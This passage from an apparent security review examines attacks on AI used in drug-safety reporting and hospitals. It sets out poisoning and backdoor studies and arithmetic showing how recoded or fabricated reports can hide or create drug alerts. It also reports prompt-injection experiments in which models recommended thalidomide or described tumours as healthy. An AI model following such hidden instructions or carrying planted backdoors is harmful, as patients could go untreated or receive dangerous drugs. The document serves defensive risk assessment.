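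| Data poisoning | *Past cases in the training data of a coding model* | *Intake, with effects on signal detection* | *The model gives one drug's liver failures a milder term* | *Test cases for that drug with known correct terms* |
| Adversarial text and images | *Odd wording or a doctored scan* | *Intake* | *The model misses the event and opens no case* | *A different model reads the same document* |
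| Supply-chain compromise | *A vendor's model or update* | *All three* | *A planted trigger changes the results for one product* | *Identical test cases before and after each update, if they contain the trigger* |
| Model extraction | *A reporting chatbot that shows its conclusions* | *Intake* | *The attacker rehearses other attacks on a copy* | *Many similar queries from one source* |
| Context-window manipulation | *Very long attachments* | *Intake and submission* | *A summary omits the decisive test result* | *The summary changes when the pages are in a different order* |
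| Model inversion and membership inference | *A search assistant trained on case reports* | *Signal detection* | *Someone learns that a patient took a certain drug* | *Repeated queries about one person* |
| Jailbreaking | *A writing assistant for staff* | *Submission* | *A periodic report plays down a risk* | *A reviewer checks the text against the case counts* |
| Denial of service | *Any public reporting channel* | *Intake and submission* | *Urgent cases reach the regulator late* | *A growing queue* |

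Most of the entry points are at intake because outsiders' text arrives there. Traditional signal detection is arithmetic in ordinary code. Text in a letter cannot alter the calculation itself, so an attacker has to change the numbers that go into it.

Agents that search safety data themselves are more exposed. Snyk (2026), in *tooluniverse-pharmacovigilance*, rated an add-on for drug-safety agents as a medium risk because it makes the agent read outside material that could contain injected instructions, including the FDA's side-effect data, drug labels and preprints. An author can put instructions in a preprint but not in a count from the FDA's database, although false reports can distort that count.

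The detection column also shows that Poojary's concern about normal-looking figures applies to prompt injection and targeted poisoning, which leave average accuracy almost unchanged, but not to denial of service, which everyone in the department would notice by the next morning.

### How five recoded reports remove an alert

The proportional reporting ratio is one of the standard signal-detection methods that CIOMS lists. It compares how large a share of a drug's reports concern a certain event with the same share for all other drugs:

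PRR = (*a*/*n*) ÷ (*c*/*m*)

Here *a* is the number of reports linking the drug to the event, and *n* is the total number of reports about the drug. The corresponding numbers for the other drugs combined are *c* and *m*.

Suppose one drug has 20 liver failures in 1,000 reports, or 2%, and all other drugs have 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. The ratio of the two rates is 2.0, a common threshold for an alert. Now suppose a manipulated model gives five of the 20 reports a milder term, such as "liver enzymes increased".

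| Change | Drug's liver failures | Drug's reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| The model recodes one report | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| The model recodes five reports | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Someone submits 333 reports of headache | 20 | 1,333 | 1.5 |

At a ratio of 1.5 the alert disappears, although the database still holds all 1,000 reports. Some alert rules also require the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to exceed 1, but it falls from about 1.3 to 0.9.

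One recoded report would have been enough here because the drug was exactly at the threshold. A strong signal is much harder to hide. If the drug had 60 liver failures and a ratio of 6, the attacker would have to recode 41 of them. Recoding is therefore most useful against weak, early signals, the ones monitoring is supposed to catch before many patients are harmed.

The headache reports achieve the same result by diluting the liver failures. This requires no attack on a model, and anyone who can submit reports can do it. Creating a false signal takes even fewer reports. If a drug has 10 liver failures in 1,000 reports, its ratio is 1.0, and 11 fabricated cases raise it to 2.1. A competitor could do this, as could an investor who expects to profit from a fall in the company's shares.

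Duplicate detection therefore matters more under attack than in normal operation. CIOMS gives it as an example of a task where missed cases have little or no effect on patient safety, which is reasonable for accidental duplicates scattered across a very large database. But 11 reworded copies of one letter all concern the same drug, and they can trigger an alert on their own if the software misses them. An attacker can also benefit from the opposite mistake, because merging six genuine liver failures into one case lowers the ratio in the example to 1.5.

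Running more statistical tests gives little protection if they all use the same counts. *Drug-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (Ying, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied four methods to FDA data and then checked the results against a Japanese database. The Japanese check is the better safeguard, provided manipulated cases have not reached both databases.

The company can also look for the recoding directly, because its records still contain the reporters' own words. A random 5% sample of the drug's 1,000 reports has only about a 23% chance of including any of the five recoded reports. Searching the original text for "liver failure" and similar phrases would find roughly 20 reports, and a person could check their coded terms against the text in an afternoon. Alternatively, the company could count all liver-related terms together, so that changing one to another doesn't change the total.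 But a broad group contains many minor blood-test results, which can hide a small excess of liver failures.

### Three amplifiers

Poojary argues that three features of drug-safety work could make a small manipulation more damaging: mandatory reporting and data exchange, slow revalidation, and the use of agents.

Companies must send cases to regulators, and they also exchange them with other companies that hold medicine authorisations. If the distributor's hidden sentence survives in the case narrative, a model at the next organisation may read it too. A wrong term spreads more easily than an instruction because it doesn't depend on another model following it. Because FDA has moved from quarterly to real-time publication, a false report can also become public sooner. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that it is unclear how the agency will assess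 or verify reports at that speed.

Sharing cases between companies can also expose an attack. A partner company that receives the original letter and codes it independently may choose "hepatic failure", and the disagreement would lead someone to investigate. If the partner receives only the finished record, it copies the error. An assessor should therefore find out whether the companies' agreements provide for sharing the original letter or only the finished record. FDA can also check against the reports that people submit to it directly, because these never pass through the company's model.

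Under industry quality rules (GxP), a company that changes a locked system must test and document it again. If this revalidation takes 12 weeks and the company handles 300 reports a day, about 25,000 reports pass through a model with a known weakness.

Until the company has dealt with the problem, it can limit the damage through the human review of all non-serious cases described earlier, which CIOMS suggests as a temporary measure. How long attackers can exploit the weakness then depends less on the validation rules than on how many trained reviewers the company still employs. CIOMS also describes starting with extensive human review and reducing it as the model proves reliable. That makes sense for ordinary errors, but a year of good results on honest letters is poor evidence of how the model will handle a letter written to deceive. Locking partly offsets the delay because a locked model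 does not learn from new cases, so nobody can poison it by sending in reports after validation.

Agents could do the most damage, because they act on their wrong answers. After misreading the distributor's letter, an agent could close the case, leave it out of the 15-day queue and send no follow-up questions, even though the treating doctor's reply might have corrected the mistake. CIOMS adds that errors can cascade where several agents depend on one another. The speed of agents also removes the days in which a colleague might have noticed the error, though *Large language models-powered agentic AI design and implementation in pharmacovigilance* presents real-time decision-making as one of their attractions.

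Poojary's proposed defence includes deterministic enforcement for agents, meaning fixed rules that apply regardless of the model's output. For example, ordinary code could prevent an agent from closing a case as non-serious if the letter mentions death, hospital or liver failure. This would stop the distributor's letter, whatever instructions its white type contains. It would also stop harmless letters containing "no liver failure" and miss phrases not on the list. A person would have to read the cases it stopped, but these would be far fewer than the total.

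The proposal also covers procedural controls, adversarial tests during validation, red teaming and federated anomaly detection, in which organisations jointly look for suspicious patterns without pooling their raw data. CIOMS reserves red teaming for very high-risk situations. Adding a few dozen deceptive letters to the validation tests costs much less than a full red-team exercise, so companies could reasonably add them for any model that processes mail from outside the company.

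### Distorted reporting without AI

Lawsuits have already changed the mix of reports in a drug-safety database without anyone touching its software. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, a study of 20 years of reports on the acne drug, found 5,278 that linked it to inflammatory bowel disease. Legal professionals had submitted 4,483 of these (85%). Most of the reports dated from 2009 to 2014, when patients were suing manufacturers in the United States, and since 2018 there have been fewer than ten a year.

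The reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the proportional reporting ratio, was 579, the highest for any side effect in the study. Removing the lawyers' reports and leaving the other counts unchanged would reduce it to roughly 87. That would still be a very strong signal, but publicity about the lawsuits may have prompted some of the remaining reports. In 2022, Miqdad, Alatta and colleagues were still asking whether the association was real in *Isotretinoin-Induced Inflammatory Bowel Disease*.

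The reports were not necessarily an attack. Many of the lawyers' clients may have had the disease, and the lawyers had a legitimate reason to report it. But lawsuits prompted the reports, so their number was a poor guide to how often the drug caused harm. The case supports the part of the threat model in which an outsider inflates a signal. It provides no evidence that anyone could suppress one, which would require either many reports that dilute the signal or influence over how the company codes its cases.

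Analysts could recognise the distortion because the database recorded who had submitted each report and when. A deliberate attacker would try to hide both clues by posing as patients and doctors and spreading the reports over several years. Language models make it easy to write hundreds of differently worded letters, so the wording may not reveal the attack either.

### Testing the mapping

The cells for prompt injection have the most experimental support. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injections succeeded in 102 of 108 trials. However, the models in that study gave advice in conversation, while a model at intake mostly fills in fields. Restricting a field to MedDRA terms prevents many kinds of bad output, but the attacker in the recoding example needs only a valid term that is wrong for the case.

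The evidence for data poisoning comes from other medical systems. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites studies in which 100 to 500 altered samples were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Whether an outsider could get that many false cases into a drug company's training data depends on how the company selects and checks the data. The evidence described earlier for adversarial examples and supply-chain compromise also comes from outside drug safety.

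The cells for the remaining classes are based mainly on analogy with other software and on the structure of the workflow. Anyone who knows a company's capacity can calculate the delay from denial of service, so the limited direct evidence hardly matters there. It is a serious problem for model extraction, because that attack depends on whether outsiders can see the model's answers, which varies by company. All entries in the detection column are based on reasoning alone.

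A company could replace some of this reasoning with measurements. It could take 300 closed cases, insert a hidden instruction in each, run them through an isolated copy of its system and count how many seriousness marks change. If none changed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 1% for that wording and that version of the model. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) takes a comparable step for administrative AI in primary care. It follows up a taxonomy of six attack classes with a simulation, using synthetic patients, to test whether someone could trigger the attacks deliberately and whether monitoring could distinguish them from accidental drift.

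Poojary's abstract describes the method as "structured threat modelling and war-gaming". The nine attack classes and three stages provide the structure, but the abstract mentions no opposing players, moves or adjudication, and does not indicate that an attacker had to respond to a defender's decision. Until someone describes such an exchange, it is safer to treat the results as a threat model.

The workflow would suit a real war game, because the umpire could judge part of each round by recalculating the reporting ratio. A red player would try to keep a dangerous drug's ratio below 2.0 with a limited number of letters, and a blue player would divide limited staff hours between random samples, text searches and follow-up calls. The umpire would still have to decide whether a hidden instruction had worked on the model, and could base that decision on success rates from a test like the one with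 300 closed cases.

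## Hospital AI: graded poisoning scenarios and laboratory injection tests

Hospitals use AI to read scans, write up consultations and suggest treatments. As in drug-safety work, assessments of how attackers could interfere have to rely largely on constructed scenarios. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi and colleagues, January 2026) draws on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks on clinical AI, none of them a documented incident. It adds a grade for the strength of the evidence behind each one.

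| Target and harm | Attacker | Path | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology model misses pneumonia in one group of patients | Insider with access to the image archive | Altered images in the retraining data | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model favours certain drugs | Insider who can rate its answers | Biased feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | Insider with system access | False feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
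| Shared pathology model misclassifies rare cancers | One compromised hospital | Manipulated updates to the shared model | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Several clinical models learn false patterns | Organised group of fake patients | Scripted visits that an AI scribe writes up | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ-matching model favours certain centres or groups | Insider at the allocation network | Altered records of past transplants | 3–5 years | Low |
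| Crisis triage model puts certain groups last | Insider with access to crisis records | Altered records of past triage | Over 1 year | Low |
| A vendor's medical model carries a hidden flaw into many hospitals | State hackers, vendor insider or competitor | Poisoned data in the vendor's training | Over 1 year | Medium |

In the pathology scenario, the hospitals use federated learning, in which each hospital trains the shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. The vendor scenario has the widest reach, affecting an estimated 50 to 200 institutions at once.

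### What the confidence grades mean

Five of the eight scenarios are graded medium, meaning that their support comes from similar studies in other fields. Three are graded low, meaning that the authors extrapolated with considerable uncertainty. None is graded high, which would require direct support from empirical studies relevant to health care.

A common attack could still receive a low grade because nobody has studied it, so the grades do not measure likelihood. They also do not determine what hospitals should address first. Abtahi and colleagues give the organ-matching and triage scenarios top defensive priority despite their low grades, because errors there could kill, and place the better-supported radiology scenario one level lower.

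Each scenario gets a single grade, even though it is a chain of steps and the evidence may be much better for some steps than for others.

### A medium-confidence scenario: the radiology insider

In one scenario, a hospital collects images to retrain a model that detects pneumonia. Someone with access to the image archive, perhaps a radiology technician, slips 250 to 300 altered images in among a million. After retraining, the model misses pneumonia in one demographic group and works normally for everyone else. The paper predicts that detection would take months, partly because staff may put the errors down to a familiar kind of bias. It assumes that the insider can alter data but not the model's code or the training process.

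The medium grade is based on two studies of image classifiers and the authors' own analysis of hospital workflows. In *BadNets*, an early version of one of these studies, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. Their classifier for handwritten digits misread almost every digit that had a small bright mark in the corner, while its accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. A second classifier mistook more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker on them for speed-limit signs.

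This is good evidence that someone can hide a behaviour in an image classifier without spoiling its test results, but weaker evidence that the technician could. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' study runs the training and can change its settings, which the researchers had to do in some of the digit experiments. The trigger was a mark that the attacker adds, whereas the radiology attack uses a characteristic of the patient. Abtahi and colleagues cite research showing that AI can recognise a patient's race from medical images, so such a trigger is conceivable, but that research did not involve poisoning. Gu and colleagues also report success with 10% of the training set poisoned, which is around 6,000 images in the standard set of 60,000 digits, while the technician has 300.

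The attack can be easier to catch than it looks from the share of altered images, 0.025%. Suppose the targeted group provides 5% of the million images and 5% of those show pneumonia. If the technician has relabelled 250 of these 2,500 pneumonia images as healthy, one in ten is wrong. Checking 1,000 images at random from the full million would have only a 22% chance of finding an altered one. But if the hospital compared the training labels with its treatment records for 30 patients from this group whom it had treated for pneumonia, the chance would be 96%. It would have to repeat the check for every group it could think of, since it would not know which one the technician had chosen.

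### A low-confidence scenario: fake patients

In the fake-patient scenario, an organiser recruits 200 to 500 people to book appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months. The recruits describe unusual heart symptoms, play them down as "probably just stress" and mention that the trouble began after a change of diet. An AI scribe, which turns consultations into written notes, accurately records what they say. When the health system retrains its diagnostic models on the notes, the models learn to rate such symptoms as less serious in real patients.

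The attack doesn't require breaking into a computer, and the false data arrives as ordinary medical records. The paper describes the attack as unprecedented and grades it low. The paper's cost estimate of $20,000 to $200,000 covers only payments of $100 to $400 per recruit, not the organisers or the appointments.

It seems too pessimistic to expect that such a scheme might never be discovered. If each of 200 recruits had a 1% chance of telling someone who reported it, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. Abtahi and colleagues put more weight on privacy law, which discourages hospitals from comparing different patients' visits. They acknowledge, though, that US and EU rules allow data processing for legitimate security purposes, so the difficulty is more organisational than legal.

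The attack also has a technical weakness, because the trigger in most backdoor experiments is rare in clean data, but many real patients change their diet. Suppose 5,000 genuine notes contain the phrase and 100 of those patients, or 2%, turn out to have heart disease. Adding 300 healthy impostors lowers the rate to 1.9%, which would hardly change what a model learns from the phrase. The attackers would need a phrase that is rare in existing notes but that the patients they want to harm will use.

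### The detection times are estimates

Abtahi and colleagues state that the detection times for these attacks come from expert judgement and are meant for planning, not as empirical findings. Nobody planted the attacks in hospitals and measured how long discovery took. The paper's summary, however, puts "6 to 12 months, or potentially never" alongside laboratory results on sample numbers, in a sentence that begins "Empirical findings demonstrate". Someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake the delay for a measurement.

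The delay would depend heavily on what the hospital does. For the radiology model, the paper proposes running the two previous versions and other vendors' models alongside the current one, and having radiologists review cases where they disagree. Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day and the models normally disagree on four, which is about how often expert radiologists disagree with one another. If one patient in 400 belongs to the targeted group and has pneumonia, the attack adds one disagreement every four days to the usual 16. A radiologist who reviewed all 17 would probably find the pneumonia without suspecting an attack. The patient would get treatment within days, but it might take many cases before anyone saw the pattern.

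This works only if the older versions were not also trained on altered images. The authors say nobody has validated the proposal, and they leave open how much it would cost and how many false alarms clinicians would tolerate.

### Whether 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough

These scenarios seem feasible in large part because of the claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, whatever the size of the dataset. If this is right, pooling a million images does not protect hospitals. An attacker who needed to poison 1% of that dataset would have to alter 10,000 images, while one who needed only 250 could finish in a few weeks.

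*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test of the claim. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each dataset, in which a trigger phrase came just before random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though these documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest dataset.

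Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours, switching from English to German and obeying harmful requests. They planted the second during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. In that case, the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked a training method in which people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns their preferences, and the chat model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker is one of these people and chooses the harmful answer whenever a trigger word appears. With 212 bad comparisons, 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger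 fell from about 75% to 44%. But the chat model became harmful only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons.

Abtahi and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their scenario about a language model that favours certain drugs. They say that 100 to 250 samples are enough and that attacks succeed with less than 1% of the data. That is true only of the reward model, which doctors and patients do not consult.

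Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Training twice on data with 3% poison gave a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%. They did not vary the size of the dataset as Souly and colleagues did, so it remains open whether share or number matters more for this kind of training. In the drug scenario, the insider contributes 100 to 200 biased ratings out of 1,000 to 5,000, or 2% to 20%. The attack fails if it needs about 2,000 biased ratings, but may well succeed if it needs 5% of the total. A narrow aim such as promoting one drug could need less. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, an attack limited to prompts about murder worked at 3%.

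*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) is the third language-model study behind the claim. One of its two experiments used tasks such as judging whether reviews were positive or comments were toxic. After training on roughly 5,000 examples, 100 of them mislabelled, a model with 3 billion parameters judged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond to be positive. With clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct, the figure was 55.6%.

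Abtahi and colleagues' summary table presents Wan and colleagues' study as evidence on clinical documentation and on federated training across hospitals, but the study included no experiments on either. Another row cites a 2018 study for results on vision transformers, a type of image model that dates from 2020. The figures may come from the supplementary sources that the table also cites, but the references beside the rows do not reliably show what researchers tested.

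Wan and colleagues also tested defences that hospitals could copy. Dropping the 6.3% of training examples that the model fitted worst removed half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 percentage points.

### What carries over to clinical systems

Hospitals should conclude from these studies that a large dataset does not in itself dilute an attack, but not that 250 is the number of poisoned documents that would compromise their own systems. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish or switch to German, which are conspicuous behaviours and easy to learn. A clinical attacker wants a believable wrong answer for certain patients, and the study leaves open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, whereas Abtahi and colleagues note that health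 care increasingly uses models with more than 100 billion. The radiology scenario concerns an image classifier, which Souly and colleagues did not study.

It is also unclear how long a backdoor would last. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. A hospital that keeps retraining its model gives an insider repeated chances to add poisoned data, but the clean data may also gradually weaken the backdoor.

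Researchers could test the radiology figure fairly cheaply. They could relabel 250 chest X-rays from one group of patients in public datasets of 10,000, 100,000 and, if they can assemble one, a million images, then train a model on each dataset and compare them. If 250 were enough at every dataset size, the model-training step would deserve a high grade. The technician's access to the data would still need separate evidence.

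Some direct evidence already exists for medical language models. Goh and colleagues describe an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation in just 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false biomedical facts in a model by directly changing 1.1% of its weights, without poisoning any data. They checked the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* is a case study of the same problem in breast cancer.

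This evidence is most relevant to the compromised-vendor scenario. It supports the idea that a hospital could buy a corrupted medical model and not notice the fault in ordinary tests. On the separate question of how an attacker gets into the vendor's training process, Abtahi and colleagues point to SolarWinds, a real attack in which hackers inserted malicious code into a company's software, which the company then distributed to thousands of organisations. That attack did not involve an AI model.

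### Testing prompt injection in medical advice

Prompt injection is easier to test than poisoning because the researcher doesn't have to train a model. An experiment can measure the success rate of one step in a scenario, but the steps before and after it remain assumptions.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, used 12 invented consultations. In each, a patient describes a complaint, asks about treatment, receives a recommendation and asks whether it is safe. The researchers added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment. For milder cases, the instructions adapted to the patient's situation and promoted red ginseng or an opioid. For more dangerous drugs, the instructions included fabricated guidelines or meta-analyses.

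The main experiment tested three inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through each consultation three times with the injection and three times without, giving 216 dialogues. The injection succeeded in 94.4% of the dialogues that contained it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 of these dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. Without an injection, the models made such a recommendation in 4 of 108 dialogues. When the patient later asked for follow-up advice, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 69.4% of the injected dialogues.

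Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Because the inexpensive models had proved so vulnerable overall, Lee and colleagues also tried this case, which they rated the riskiest, on three leading models of October 2025. In these tests, the injected instructions arrived before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without the injection. The sample is very small, and five successes in five runs are still compatible with a true success rate of about 55%. Newer models have also replaced all six, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest.

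The experiment confirmed that an attacker who can write into the conversation can steer the model, even towards a drug that it would never otherwise recommend. Lee and colleagues assumed that the attacker has this access, and they have in mind malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension. That is possible, but an extension that can change what the patient sends can often change what the patient sees, so its author could rewrite the model's answer on the screen without prompt injection. The result matters more for systems that read outside documents, as in the distributor's letter to the drug company, but the researchers did not test instructions in documents.

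They also assumed that nobody intervenes. The patient's lines were scripted, and Lee and colleagues list the absence of clinicians as a limitation. How much this matters depends on the drug. Thalidomide and oxycodone require a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist would normally have to make the same mistake. If they stopped nine out of ten such recommendations, an attack that worked on the model 94% of the time would get through about 9% of the time. Anyone can buy red ginseng, so no professional would have a chance to step in, although the study rates most of the ginseng cases as less harmful than the thalidomide case. The models recommended ginseng in all 45 dialogues designed to promote it, including one in which the patient had blood in the stool, which can be a sign of cancer.

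### Hidden instructions in cancer images

An attacker can also put instructions in an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. These included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. The researchers asked four general-purpose models to describe each image and carried out 594 attacks. They injected an instruction to name the organ but describe it as healthy, placing it in the text of the request, in the image, or in another image shown just before it.

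| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack worked on every model and every type of image. But the first column shows that none of the models was fit to look for cancer, as even the best missed one obvious tumour in six. A hospital would presumably use a better system, and the experiment does not show whether that system would also follow instructions written in an image.

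Clusmann and colleagues also tried hiding the text by using tiny letters or dark grey letters on black. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed faint instructions about as readily as clear ones. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% with clear text to 14% with faint text, which is lower than its rate without any attack. They describe the small and faint versions as not obvious to human observers, but do not report showing them to any radiologists.

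The researchers also tested two defences. One was a sentence reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards, and the other was a second model that checked the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. With the ethical reminder, the share of attacks on it that succeeded fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

As in the study of medical advice, the researchers placed the instructions themselves. They argue that an attacker could add them before an image reaches the hospital, because patients often bring scans from outside clinics on a disc. This route is more plausible than a browser extension, since hospitals accept these discs every day and the instruction travels with the image. The attacker would still need a reason to hide a particular patient's cancer. The experiment also used single images, whereas a real CT examination contains many,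 so the attacker would need to put the text where the model will read it.

The assumption that no clinician notices is harder to defend here than for a chatbot. Clusmann and colleagues deliberately chose tumours that looked highly suspicious, and a radiologist who viewed the scan would very probably see them. The attack is dangerous in workflows where nobody looks at scans the model has labelled healthy.

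Human approval of the model's actions would not catch this attack. Goh and colleagues recommend that a clinician approve high-impact actions, such as changing a patient's record or making a referral. That would stop a manipulated model from ordering the wrong treatment, but a model that reports a healthy liver makes no referral, so the clinician has nothing to approve. To catch the attack, the hospital needs people to read at least some of the scans on which the model found nothing.

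## Judging plausibility without confirmed incidents: a rule-based assessment

Each hospital experiment measured one step of an attack, but an assessor has to judge whole scenarios, including steps nobody has tested. Two assessors can reach different verdicts from the same documents. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to reduce this variation by turning the judgement into rules that a computer evaluates. (This Huang is not the author of MAESTRO.) They take their list of attacks from MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue mentioned earlier.

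### MITRE ATLAS and its evidence labels

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. Both catalogues sort attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and technique (a way of achieving it). According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, the May 2026 release of ATLAS contains 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Fourteen tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder who moves through a hospital network towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The two new ones are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy.

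The case studies are not all confirmed incidents. In one, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

Since September 2025, each technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has carried a label for how well attested it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Prompt injection is "realized", according to insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS entry. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that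 users can now filter the catalogue by these labels.

A technique's label reflects its use anywhere, so it is the same whatever defenses an organization has. Prompt injection would be "realized" both for a drug company that strips hidden text from every letter and for one that strips nothing. Each label also covers a single technique, whereas each confidence grade for the hospital scenarios covers a whole chain of steps.

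The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, likewise describes ATT&CK and similar frameworks as retrospective. The criticism is only partly fair to ATLAS. Its lowest label requires only a research result, so the catalogue can include attacks that no criminal has tried. But rules built on ATLAS cannot cover unpublished attacks.

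### From documents to control scores

Huang and colleagues start with material that an outsider can inspect, such as configuration files, test logs, access settings and lists of software components. A manager's assurance that the system is secure does not count. The assessor uses this material to score each of 62 controls from 0 to 3 against a written rubric. For example, a system with no limit on how many requests users can send scores 0, one with a fixed limit scores 1, one with a separate limit for each customer scores 2, and one with a limit that adapts to behaviour scores 3. If the assessor finds no evidence of a control, that control scores 0 even if it exists.

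This method should suit regulated workflows well because the law already requires companies to keep written procedures and records. The list of controls mainly covers software and its management, but users can extend it. For example, a drug company would want to add human review of cases that the model marks non-serious.

The framework describes attackers by their position. A supply-chain attacker can influence components the organisation gets from others. An attacker at the public interface can only send requests to the running system. An insider can read or change data as part of the job.

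Most of the attackers in earlier sections fit one of these positions. The radiology technician is an insider, and whoever corrupts a vendor's medical model is a supply-chain attacker. The distributor is closest to the public-interface attacker, although he never sees the model's answer. The fake patients are harder to place because they are outsiders whose words end up in the training data. An assessor who considered only the three positions could overlook them.

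### One rule worked through

ATLAS lists mitigations for each technique. Huang and colleagues decide which controls provide each mitigation, and whether a control is mandatory or can substitute for another. They then calculate the strength of the mitigation:

strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute)

If a mitigation has only one of the two kinds of control, the other term is omitted. The policy also divides a technique's mitigations into core ones, which block the attack itself, and optional ones, such as monitoring. The rules assign the technique the highest feasibility level whose condition is met.

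| Feasibility level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | A core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | A core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | A core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | Every core mitigation has strength 3, and every optional one at least 2 |

The following example rule for model extraction is based on this template. Huang and colleagues suggest access control and request limits as core mitigations for such attacks, and monitoring as an optional one. In this example, either abuse detection or performance monitoring counts as monitoring.

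KServe, an open-source platform for running AI models, received scores of 2 for access control, 1 for request limits, 0 for abuse detection and 2 for performance monitoring. The core mitigations, access control and request limits, therefore have strengths of 2 and 1. The optional mitigation covers abuse detection and performance monitoring and takes the higher of their scores, 2. Because request limits have a strength of 1, the feasibility of model extraction is 2.

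Better monitoring would not change this result. If KServe set a separate request limit for each customer, its score for request limits would rise to 2 and feasibility would fall to 1. Feasibility would fall to 0 only if KServe had the top score for both access control and request limits.

### What the proofs and tests establish

Huang and colleagues proved four properties of their rules:

- Every result lies on the scale from 0 to 3.
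- Every possible set of control scores produces a result.
- The result is always the highest level whose condition holds.
- Raising a control's score never raises feasibility.

The proofs use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver looked for counterexamples in 302 queries covering 32 mitigations and 54 techniques, and found none. The fourth property matters most in practice, since a company should not get a worse rating for adding a filter. But the proofs only show that the rules are consistent. All four would still succeed if someone forgot to list human review among the core mitigations for hidden instructions.

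The researchers then applied the rules to five open-source projects, using the 15 controls that a public code repository can provide evidence for. They recalculated the results as if eight of those controls had the top score.

| Project | Techniques at level 3, before and after | Techniques at level 0, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| KServe (runs AI models) | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 |
| vLLM (runs language models) | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
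| Ultralytics (image recognition) | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 |
| TorchServe (runs AI models) | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
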